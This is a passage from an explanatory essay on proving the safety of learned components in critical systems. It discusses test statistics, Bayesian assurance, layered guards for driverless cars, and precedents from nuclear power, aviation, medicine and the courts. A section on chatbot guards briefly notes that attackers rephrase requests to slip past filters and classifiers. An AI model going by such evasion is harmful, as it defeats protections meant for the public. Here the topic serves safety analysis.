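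Littlewood and Strigini point out that arguments about how to represent prior ignorance can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. The 3/n rule gives a somewhat different number because it calculates something different. Most of the other assumptions make the test look stronger than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must recognise every failure when it happens and show that nothing builds up inside the system that would make its future behaviour differ from its past behaviour.

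Requiring a failure rate of one in a billion hours is less extreme than it may sound. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Developers normally repair faults as they find them, so the program improves during the test, but too slowly to make the test practical. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs and fitted a trend in which each repair cut the failure rate by a constant factor. On this trend, developers of one program would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and waiting for the last of these to appear would alone take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Common faults show up early. The rare ones take longest to find, and removing them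 lowers the failure rate least. A repair may also introduce a new fault.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months. An eye screener is closer to this case than a pedestrian detector, which has to process many images a second. But the screener's testers need photographs of real patients with known diagnoses, and they can't collect ten of those a second.

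### What knowledge of the design adds

Aircraft software does get approved, and its safety record is good. Engineers get the missing confidence from knowing how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby outline the process. Engineers list the hazards, write requirements that remove or limit them, design a system that meets the requirements, and check that the finished program follows the design. They must also show that any other code in the program is harmless.

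A railway interlock must never give two trains a green signal for crossing routes. An engineer can write that rule down, trace every path through the program, and show that none breaks it. The result covers combinations of trains that no tester has tried. It gives a reason to think that dangerous faults are absent, though the engineer may have made a mistake or forgotten a hazard.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that no existing method could confirm extreme reliability in complex software. If a development method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even ten successes out of ten give only 11/12, or about 92%. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system rather than the system itself. Littlewood and Strigini suggested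 using separate, simple safety systems so that the complex software doesn't need to be extremely reliable.

Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful about conventional software, because later mathematics made better use of a moderately strong belief.

### Combining belief with testing

That mathematics is *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to give a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, which hardly anyone can do honestly. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains the conservative version, in which the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". The method then uses the most pessimistic of all the complete sets of probabilities that fit this statement.

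Bloomfield and Rushby consider a program that an assessor is 95% confident has no faults. They report that if it then runs for n hours without failing, it is likely to run for about another 10n hours without failing.

The arithmetic shows what "likely" means here. Let p be the prior confidence that there are no faults. A program without faults never fails. A faulty one fails at some unknown rate λ, and its chance of lasting n hours is e^(−λn). So, after n clean hours,

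chance of another 10n clean hours = [p + (1 − p)e^(−11λn)] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λn)]

The method picks the λ that makes this chance smallest. With p at 95%, the worst case is a fault that shows itself about once in every 4n hours. Such a fault is rare enough to have a good chance of slipping through the test, and common enough to strike within the next 10n hours. The results for several levels of prior confidence are:

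| Prior confidence in no faults | Guaranteed chance of 10n clean hours, before testing | After n clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 95% | 95% | 96.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.3% |

Without prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a program that has run for n failure-free hours a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of running for another 10n without failure. A 95% prior belief that the program has no faults raises this to at least 96.4%, but the test contributed only 1.4 percentage points of that. An assessor who wants a 99.9% chance of no failure over the next 10n hours needs to be about 99.86% sure beforehand that the program has no faults. The argument therefore depends on whether the engineers understand the design well enough to justify such a number.

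### Starting with a small fleet

Even with the factor of ten, a billion hours of service would require 100 million hours of testing. *Bootstrapping* reduces this further by requiring less evidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 series, which had by then made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before approval might provide about 1,000. On the first day, a regulator needs only enough evidence to cover the first six months and the few aircraft that will fly in them.

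In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, the fleet will run for about 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough. One copy could complete them in 14 months. If the first year passes without a failure, the total reaches 110,000 hours, which supports a forecast for the next 1.1 million. After five such rounds, the total exceeds a billion hours.

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of driverless cars, objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence, and they agree with him. They also accept his point that early users bear more risk. In the worst case above, the chance of a failure is up to 3.6% in every round, but each round is about eleven times as long as the one before, so the first passengers may face about eleven times the hourly risk of the next group.

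Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical because the risk is tolerable from the start and later experience only lowers the estimated risk. The reply is sound if the initial confidence is high enough. A 3.6% chance of a crash in the first year would not be tolerable in an airliner, so 95% confidence is better read as an illustration than as a standard. If the engineers have overestimated their understanding, the first passengers face a higher risk than estimated.

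*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that also applies the method to driverless cars, tying each stage of a fleet's expansion to a conservative forecast of failure-free driving. Software updates are a problem here too. Some newer methods apply evidence from before an update to the updated car, but they require further assumptions about how the change affects safety.

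### Why a learned component breaks the argument

A pedestrian detector with a known miss rate has faults, so the prior confidence that it has none is zero. This is the case in the top row of the table, and the method can't work in that form.

The mathematics allows an assessor to start from a weaker belief, such as 80% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends the method to tests in which some failures occur, and other researchers have made a preliminary attempt to apply it to classifiers. But the assessor has no good reason for the 80%. An engineer could justify a belief about the interlock by comparing its program with a rule, but there is no written definition of a pedestrian to compare a detector with. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers hope a component that works on the training examples will work on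 similar ones, but have no strong method to guarantee it.

Choosing training data carefully gives developers some control, but less than it seems. Developers who worry about racial bias in a loan program can remove race from the data, but the program may use a substitute such as the applicant's postcode. The National Academies describe a related difficulty with images. Photographs differ from one another in so many pixels that it is hard to define which situations a training set covers, and nobody can find the gaps by looking inside the network.

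More driving doesn't make up for a weak starting belief. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts with 80% confidence and has seen 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an older setting raises that confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Confidence then levels off at a value determined by the starting assumptions.

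Repairing the component after each failure may not rescue it either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Koopman in which two systems both fail once in a million demands:

- One has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands. After a billion demands, testers have seen practically all of them.
- The other has 100,000 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion demands. After a billion demands, testers have seen about 1% of them.

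If the developers fix every fault they have seen, the first system is nearly free of serious faults and the second is almost as dangerous as before. Bloomfield and Rushby think that driving resembles the second case, because strange situations keep arising and seldom repeat. If they are right, a long list of corrected faults is weak evidence that few remain.

### Guards and layers

Bloomfield and Rushby would give the learned component as little credit as possible in the safety case and rely on guards, as engineers already do with bought-in software of unknown quality.

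An unmanned aircraft is a good candidate for a conventional guard if it is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A learned program can fly it freely within that block, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system turns it back at the boundary. The guard works regardless of why the aircraft is leaving. Designers can also change the task to make a guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own fenced track instead of a lane in traffic.

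When unreliable parts are combined, a situation that makes one fail may well make the other fail too. A guard that probably has no faults also avoids this problem, because a guard without faults won't fail however difficult the situation. Suppose a learned component fails once in 1,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that its guard has no relevant faults. Even if a faulty guard would fail every time the component did, the overall chance of failure is at most 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. This estimate doesn't assume that the two fail independently, but it does require the guard to cover the hazard in question.

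Real roads need more than one safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements for a driverless car, and the fullest of them combines all of these:

| Part | What it adds | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and control | Drives the car | Nobody can give strong assurance for it |
| Guard that checks each planned action against the car's picture of the road | Blocks unsafe manoeuvres | Overlooks anything missing from the picture |
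| Second, different perception system that contributes to the picture | Should leave fewer objects out | May overlook the same objects |
| Conventional emergency backup | Strong assurance against the hazards it covers | Brakes abruptly, and perhaps too often |
| Several such backups, each for narrow conditions | Better-timed and gentler interventions | Something must recognise the conditions correctly |

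The strong safety claim depends only on the conventional backups. The learned layers above them make the car pleasant enough to use. Suppose the main system detects a cardboard box ahead and plans to drive over it. The emergency backup can't distinguish a box from a rock, so it will brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer that also detects only an unidentified object can change lanes well before that. This layer's reliability needs only modest evidence, because a mistake leads to hard braking rather than a crash.

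The last row of the table concerns the car's *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which it is allowed to operate. Bloomfield and Rushby would divide these into much smaller sets, which they call micro-ODDs. In slow traffic, a forward-looking radar connected to the brakes may be enough as a backup. On a motorway the car has to look further ahead, and slowing down gradually is safer than an emergency stop. Each backup then has an easier job, and its engineers have fewer situations to analyse.

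Engineers can also count minor violations before anyone gets hurt. If the safety case assumes that each car keeps one metre away from pedestrians, frequent breaches by one car may point to a dirty sensor, while frequent breaches across the fleet suggest that the safety case is wrong.

### When the guard has to see

The navigation system can find the edge of a block of airspace without machine learning, but a guard that protects pedestrians has to detect them. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this may itself require a learned component.

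On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then alternated between classifying her as "other" and as a vehicle. The classification changed to bicycle at 2.6 seconds, to unknown at 1.5 and back to bicycle at 1.2. Because the label kept changing, the car never reliably predicted her path. A safeguard that relied on the same perception data would therefore have had no reliable prediction to check the car's plan against.

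A cruder guard could ignore labels and brake for any solid object ahead, roughly as automatic braking does in some ordinary cars. But the American Automobile Association found that current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against side-on collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, many of which emergency braking does not address. They mention a counterargument that the cause of an emergency matters little in the last second, when a car can only brake or swerve. A small set of well-tested emergency responses might then cover more situations than it seems to, though somebody would still have to show that the car picks the right response.

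The guard could instead have its own learned perception with a simpler task. The main system has to identify whether an object is a cyclist and which way she is looking, while the guard only has to detect that something is there and keep a generous box of space around it. This seems easier to get right, but Bloomfield and Rushby say credible assurance is still difficult. Giving the guard a different design or different sensors may help, but no test can establish that the two systems fail independently at the rates that matter. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise driverless taxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. A car's main and guard perception systems could easily both have been trained without any example of such an accident.

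Bloomfield and Rushby find another design more promising, in which the car uses its picture of the road to predict what its sensors will detect next. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes, the prediction fails, and a slower reasoning system looks for an explanation. It may infer that a white truck the cameras can't distinguish from the clouds is blocking the view, and slow the car down. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this design to justify only modest confidence, so they keep the conventional backup underneath.

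Engineers can give stronger assurance for a conventional pedestrian safeguard than for a learned one, but the conventional safeguard reacts crudely and is worse at detecting hazards. Layering the two reduces how often either weakness matters. It doesn't give strong assurance of protecting a pedestrian whom the learned layers miss and the conventional backup can't handle.

### The case for trusting the learned part

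Bloomfield and Rushby call the opposing view the *trustworthiness* perspective. Its supporters want to build a safety case for the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. They would list the hazards the detector must handle, collect training data that covers them, and measure the result. Dong and colleagues, who estimate how often a component misclassifies inputs from real use, partly take this approach.

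The pedestrian problem is the best argument for this view. If every adequate guard needs learned perception, somebody has to assess that perception, and refusing to give it credit leaves the hazard unchanged. Better perception also detects danger earlier, so the car can slow down gently instead of stopping abruptly. Supporters could add that Waymo's crash record comes from whole cars that rely heavily on learned components.

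The methods are still limited. Bloomfield and Rushby note that techniques which guarantee a stable answer under small changes to an image work only for fairly simple systems, not for a driverless car's object detector. A stable answer may also be wrong. They also complain that work in this tradition often fails to assess realistically how much harm a component could do, and so how much confidence is needed. A record like Waymo's can show that a fleet has fewer crashes than human drivers, but that is much weaker than the claim that it fails only once in a billion hours.

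Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between the two sides, with safety cases that give the learned part anywhere from no credit to full credit. They also accept that statistically valid testing may be enough where failures don't pose an immediate and frequent threat to life. Relying on such testing is easier to justify for the eye screener than for the pedestrian detector, because a later appointment may catch the screener's milder misses. The two sides disagree mainly about how much credit a learned part deserves in the most dangerous uses. There the dependability side has the stronger case for now, because its opponents have good methods for measuring moderate error rates but no substitute for an engineer's knowledge of the interlock.

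### When no simple guard exists

Conventional safeguards are harder to specify for language than for physical systems. A one-metre gap between a car and a pedestrian is easy to define, but no short rule separates a dangerous question about a virus from a microbiologist's ordinary one. A filter that blocks certain words would stop the microbiologist and miss an attacker who rephrases the request. Telling the two apart depends on what the question means, so in practice the safeguard is another learned classifier.

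The objection to the dependability view is that it offers little here except advice not to deploy. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of the premise, concluding that guards built on general rules, such as ethical principles, can't provide assurance for general-purpose AI because applying a rule correctly depends on knowing the situation. For example, a chatbot asked to rewrite an essay may be helping someone who writes in a second language or helping a student plagiarise.

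Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers narrow the task, since a medical adviser has no need to answer questions about chemical weapons. Some outputs can also be checked regardless of how the AI produced them. For example, a conventional tool can test a schedule or a piece of code against the requirements. Where a safeguard has to be another learned model, Bloomfield and Rushby would place it outside the main one. A safeguard trained into the chatbot itself depends on the same interpretation of the request, so an error in that interpretation would probably affect both.

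They expect only weak assurance from an external learned guard, partly because they believe language models have no real model of the world. That belief is disputed, and they themselves mention evidence that world models may emerge in training. But they don't need it to make their case, because nobody can inspect the guard well enough to justify strong prior confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider current practice far too weak for the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Developers rely heavily on red teams, people who try to provoke harmful answers. In aviation, by comparison, assuring the most critical software typically costs more than developing it. No amount of money can currently buy that level of assurance for a chatbot's guard, so they would also add protection outside the AI, such as antidotes and controls on dangerous materials. If the guard missed a harmful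 request, that alone would then not be enough to cause a disaster. But it is much harder to say who is responsible for a backup that depends on society rather than the machine.

### Where the National Academies stand

The National Academies reach a similar conclusion about physical systems in a 2025 report. It notes that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while conventional methods let critical subsystems reach failure rates below 1 in a billion. The report calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, but a more careful one would be unlikely to close a gap of seven orders of magnitude.

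The report concludes that engineers will have to build systems that make safe decisions while their perception remains substantially uncertain. A car that meets something unfamiliar should slow down, leave more space, and record the event so that developers can retrain the component. But current methods are poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so the car may fail to take these precautions when they matter most.

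Standards bodies are only beginning to write rules for learned components, and some standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. The National Academies' main finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them if learned components are to make safety-critical systems safer. The Academies want changes in research, training and engineering practice, and less attention to how well an algorithm performs in isolation. They don't call for a general ban on learned components, but they say their report "does not advocate for the public to broadly trust" safety-critical systems that use them.

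## What nuclear power, aviation, medicine, forecasting and the courts accepted

Society already relies on probabilities where errors can kill people. Regulators calculate the chance that a reactor will melt down, and juries convict people with the help of DNA statistics. Supporters of learned components can cite these practices as precedents for accepting a pedestrian detector with a known miss rate, but each field accepted a particular kind of number for a particular purpose, and most kept other protection in case the number was wrong.

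### Nuclear power

America's first reactor regulators used almost no probabilities. They chose a set of severe accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and required every plant to have equipment that could cope with them. Engineers call such fixed requirements *deterministic*. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the possible consequences of a reactor accident. According to a 2016 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, some experts refused to estimate how likely such an accident was. They thought giving any number would lend credence to the idea that the probability could be estimated.

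In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hired a contractor to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. The contractor put it between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC attributed the wide range to *common-cause* failures, in which one mistake disables several parts at once, and it didn't publish the study.

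By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed better tools. A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. An *event tree* works forwards from a first mishap and branches according to whether each safety system works. Suppose a pipe leaks once in 100 years and two backup pumps each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, a leak with no working pump happens once in 100 million years. If a tenth of pump failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as faulty maintenance, such a leak happens about once in a million years.

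The AEC used these methods in the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which Norman Rasmussen of MIT led and the NRC published in 1975. The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The NRC's press release went further and put the chance of a person living near a plant dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven outside experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but much of its execution poor. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain the error bounds were too narrow. The study lacked data on many failures, handled failures with a common cause badly and used some wrong statistical methods. Other errors made reactors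 look more dangerous than they were. For example, the study did not account for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during the 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

Lewis and colleagues pointed out that no fault tree can be mathematically complete, so one could always be missing a path to disaster. One of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns are much rarer than experience alone had shown.

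The NRC accepted the findings in a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January 1979. It withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary and called the overall estimate of accident risk unreliable. But it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and allowed its staff to use it to compare designs and rank accident sequences. Staff could estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a deliberately pessimistic analysis. They could not use the study's estimates as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

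Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of meltdown. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. *The Reactor Safety Study*, by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, says PRA had been dead for two months. Both major investigations of the accident recommended using PRA more.

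The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers better than its estimate of the meltdown rate. American commercial reactors had run for perhaps 500 reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one happening so soon was about 2.5%. But a single partial meltdown is weak evidence about a rate. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the review panel, later told an NRC audience that the study's frequencies were "more or less right".

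The NRC's policy statement *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) sets out the agency's lasting position that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) complements the deterministic rules and does not replace them. The agency keeps to *defence in depth*, the principle that safety must never depend completely on any single element of a plant's design, maintenance or operation. PRA helps engineers find weak layers of defence and rules that are stricter than they need to be. The NRC uses its numerical safety goals to guide rules for the whole industry, not to license individual plants.

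The statement also gives a good reason for using numbers. Deterministic rules already involve judgements about probability, because regulators leave out accidents they consider too improbable, such as a rupture of the reactor vessel. Calculating the probabilities opens those judgements to criticism. The NRC adds that uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, which PRA often reveals but does not create.

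Risk assessment may have made nuclear power safer, but it didn't prevent every disaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of Wellock's book on the subject, reports that the rate of nuclear incidents fell more than fourfold after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It credits risk assessment, though training and equipment also changed in those years. In 2011, an earthquake larger than experts had thought the fault could produce sent a 14-metre wave over the sea wall at Fukushima in Japan and flooded the backup generators. WASH-1400 had rated tsunamis a negligible risk because designers would allow for the largest waves they expected.

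Progress towards acceptance was uneven. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that the eventual success has hidden decades of frustrated attempts to find accident probabilities. The regulator finally accepted a method for ranking dangers and checking rules, used alongside physical barriers that a plant must have whatever the calculation shows.

### Aviation

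The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from a calculation. Regulators estimated from past experience that serious accidents happened about once in a million hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They required new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each destroy it. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives one in a billion hours for each. The regulators also set a deterministic rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable.

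For hardware, engineers can combine the measured failure rates of parts. They can't do this for software, because testing can't establish rates as low as one in a billion. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, therefore assigns each program a level based on how much harm its failure could do. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, has to meet 71 objectives, while level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, has to meet 26. One level A objective is to test that every condition in each decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting the objectives for a level doesn't entitle a developer to claim any failure rate. Supporters of learned components therefore can't cite the one-in-a-billion target as a case of regulators accepting a measured probability for software.

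ACAS X is a much closer precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored its development at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to replace an older system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how sensors err, and assigned penalties to collisions and needless alerts. A computer then calculated the action with the lowest expected penalty for each combination of relative height, speed and time to collision. The aircraft carries the results as a large table.

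Developers and regulators judge such a system largely by its *risk ratio* in simulations:

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability of a near collision without it

A near collision occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Testers draw simulated encounters from a model fitted to radar recordings of real traffic. If 2,000 of a million encounters would end in a near collision without the collision avoidance system and 200 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. Some of those 200 encounters might have ended safely without the system. Testers count these induced near collisions separately, because a system that creates new dangers may be unacceptable even if it removes more than it creates.

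Aviation accepts a safety component that is known to fail in some dangerous cases, because nobody expects a risk ratio of zero. But air traffic controllers and pilots normally keep aircraft apart, and ACAS X acts only when they haven't. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, so it is practical to simulate a large part of what it could meet. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues also proved which advice is safe under stated assumptions about how pilots respond, and found cases where an early version of ACAS X's table conflicted with the proof. Nobody can write a comparable proof for a pedestrian detector, because its input is millions of pixels.

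Simulations also depend on assumptions about people. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The older warning system told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller who had told them to descend. Engineers later improved how the system reverses its advice when a crew does the opposite.

### Why airliners may be a special case

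John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, doubts that aviation's success shows that engineers can calculate extreme reliability. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), he asks why airliners appear to be as reliable as predicted when the literature describes seemingly insurmountable problems with such calculations. In *Rational Accidents*, he treats airliners as an exception to the rule that tests and models can't establish near-perfect reliability. He explains that manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly very large numbers of similar aircraft, and investigators study every crash. Manufacturers design each new airliner using lessons from earlier ones, often learned from fatal crashes.

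Reactors lack this advantage because they are few and their designs vary. By the 3/n rule, showing that meltdowns happen less than once in 20,000 reactor-years takes 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The world's 440 or so reactors would need more than 130 years to accumulate that record. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, but the world fleet would still need about half a century to complete the 3 billion failure-free hours that the one-in-a-billion target requires. The service record therefore supports a target that low only if evidence from older designs also counts for newer ones.

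When Boeing updated its old 737 design to make the 737 MAX, it added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Downer observes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that passengers would probably have died if the adjacent seats had been occupied. Investigators found that the factory had left out the bolts that held the panel, an error that no calculation about the design would reveal.

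Bloomfield and Rushby give more of the credit for aviation's reliability to engineers' knowledge of how each design works. They have a point, since largely new flight software has entered service without causing a wave of crashes, and the record of older aircraft can't fully explain that. Developers can't inspect learned components as they would conventional software, and often replace them before a long record accumulates, so neither explanation gives much reason to expect the same reliability from them.

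### Forecasting

Weather forecasters perhaps have the best evidence that their probabilities are calibrated. The US weather service has published the chance of rain nationwide since 1965. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared thousands of forecasts from Chicago with what happened, and found that it rained about as often as the forecasters had stated.

Experts don't become calibrated just by estimating probabilities for a living. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead reported on doctors who had estimated the chance of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients with coughs. When the doctors put the chance at nearly 90%, only about one in five patients had it. The doctors may have leaned towards caution, because missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. They also got much less feedback than weather forecasters do. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance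 of rain on 50 days a year expects about five of them to be wet and will soon notice if 15 are. If a disaster had a 1 in a million chance of happening each day, someone forecasting it daily would wait about 2,700 years on average to see the first one.

Tornado warnings are a better comparison for a safety component, because tornadoes are rare and dangerous. About seven in ten American tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters still miss some tornadoes. The public accepts this largely because sheltering for half an hour is a minor inconvenience. But Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, presumably because some residents had stopped responding.

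The weather forecasting precedent supports acting on a score whose calibration people can check every day, but it depends on forecasts not affecting the weather. A classifier doesn't meet that condition, because an attacker who learns what it blocks can change the request.

### Medicine

Doctors treat patients before they are certain of the diagnosis. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave a rule for when this is justified. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and C the cost of treating one who doesn't. Treatment has an average benefit of pB and an average cost of (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

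p > C / (C + B)

If a drug for blood clots does 19 times as much good to a patient with a clot as harm to one without, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of a clot is above a threshold of 5%. If a harsher treatment did only one and a half times as much good as harm, the threshold would be 40%. In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a further test. A risky test is worth doing only in a middle range of probabilities, where its result could change the decision. Below that range the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above it the doctor should treat without testing.

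A developer can use the rule to set an operating threshold if the score is calibrated at that threshold. If an eye screener gives a score of 5% to patients who have a 20% chance of disease, a clinic using a 5% threshold will send home many people it should treat. Errors in scores far from the threshold matter less, because a score of 60% that should be 90% leads to the same decision.

Medicine offers a clear precedent for acting on a probability far from certainty. But doctors usually have trial evidence of a treatment's benefits and harms. They can also see the patient again, stop a drug that isn't working, and ask whether the patient accepts the risk. A pedestrian, by contrast, hasn't agreed to the detector's threshold and may be killed by its first mistake.

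### The courts

The same rule can apply to a criminal trial. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 18th century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. But courts avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt, and they treat statistical evidence more cautiously than this calculation suggests.

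The usual DNA statistic is the *random match probability*, the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would match the crime scene sample. It isn't the probability that the defendant is innocent. If the figure is 1 in a million and 10 million people could have committed the crime, about ten innocent people would match in addition to the guilty one. Without other evidence, a matching person would have about a 1 in 11 chance of being the source.

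Laboratory errors can matter more than chance matches. Suppose the random match probability is 1 in a billion, but a laboratory mixes up samples and reports a false match in 1 case in 1,000. An innocent suspect then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing to match, and lowering the random match probability would hardly change that. The random match probability can therefore be correct and still be almost no guide to how reliable the laboratory's report is.

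Courts have rejected poorly supported probability calculations. In a 1964 robbery case in Los Angeles, a prosecutor multiplied made-up probabilities for features such as a yellow car, a beard and a moustache to get a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would fit the description. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968 because no evidence supported the individual probabilities and the features weren't independent, since men with beards usually have moustaches too. The contractor that the AEC hired in the 1960s had similar trouble with failures that occur together.

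In 1993 the US Supreme Court listed a technique's known or potential error rate among the things a federal judge should consider before admitting scientific evidence. Courts still admit fingerprint evidence, even though a council of presidential science advisers reported in 2016 that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. Lawyers can question the examiner about such figures in front of the jury.

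Even a sound statistic may not be enough to convict someone. Suppose that 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and one refuses, but nobody can tell which one. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, well above Blackstone's 91%, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict one of them on that evidence alone. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained this by the evidence's lack of *sensitivity*, meaning that it would be the same if the prisoner on trial were the innocent one. An honest witness who saw the defendant's face would probably have testified differently if the defendant hadn't taken part.

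A DNA match is more like the witness, because an innocent person would probably not have matched. This may help explain why England's Court of Appeal decided in 2017 that a DNA match can sometimes be enough to put a case to a jury without other evidence. A pedestrian detector's score is also sensitive in this sense, since it depends on the shape in front of the camera. A chatbot classifier that blocked someone because users in their country ask more dangerous questions would rely on the kind of evidence courts distrust. Blocking an answer is much less serious than sending someone to prison, so the legal objection is strongest where a flag leads to a police report or a permanent ban.

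### Applying the medical rule to catastrophe

A component deciding whether to stop a system is like a doctor deciding whether to treat a suspected disease. C becomes the harm done by a needless stop, and B the harm that a needed stop prevents. If B is a million times C, the component should stop the system whenever the chance of catastrophe is above the threshold of 1/1,000,001, or about one in a million. By this reasoning, preventing one catastrophe justifies almost a million needless stops.

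Checking whether a score is calibrated at that level is much harder than choosing the threshold. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that cases the component lets through just below the threshold lead to catastrophe less than once in a million times. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 3 million labelled cases with scores in that range and no catastrophes among them. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take about 100 catastrophes, which means about 100 million cases if the true rate were one in a million.

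The ratio of a million may also be too low. Suppose a needless refusal wastes one minute of a chatbot user's time, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people who would each have lived another 40 years. In lost time alone, the attack is about 21 billion times as harmful. The threshold falls to about 1 in 21 billion, so the test would need about 63 billion cases. But a car that brakes needlessly on a motorway may kill someone, which raises C and therefore the threshold.

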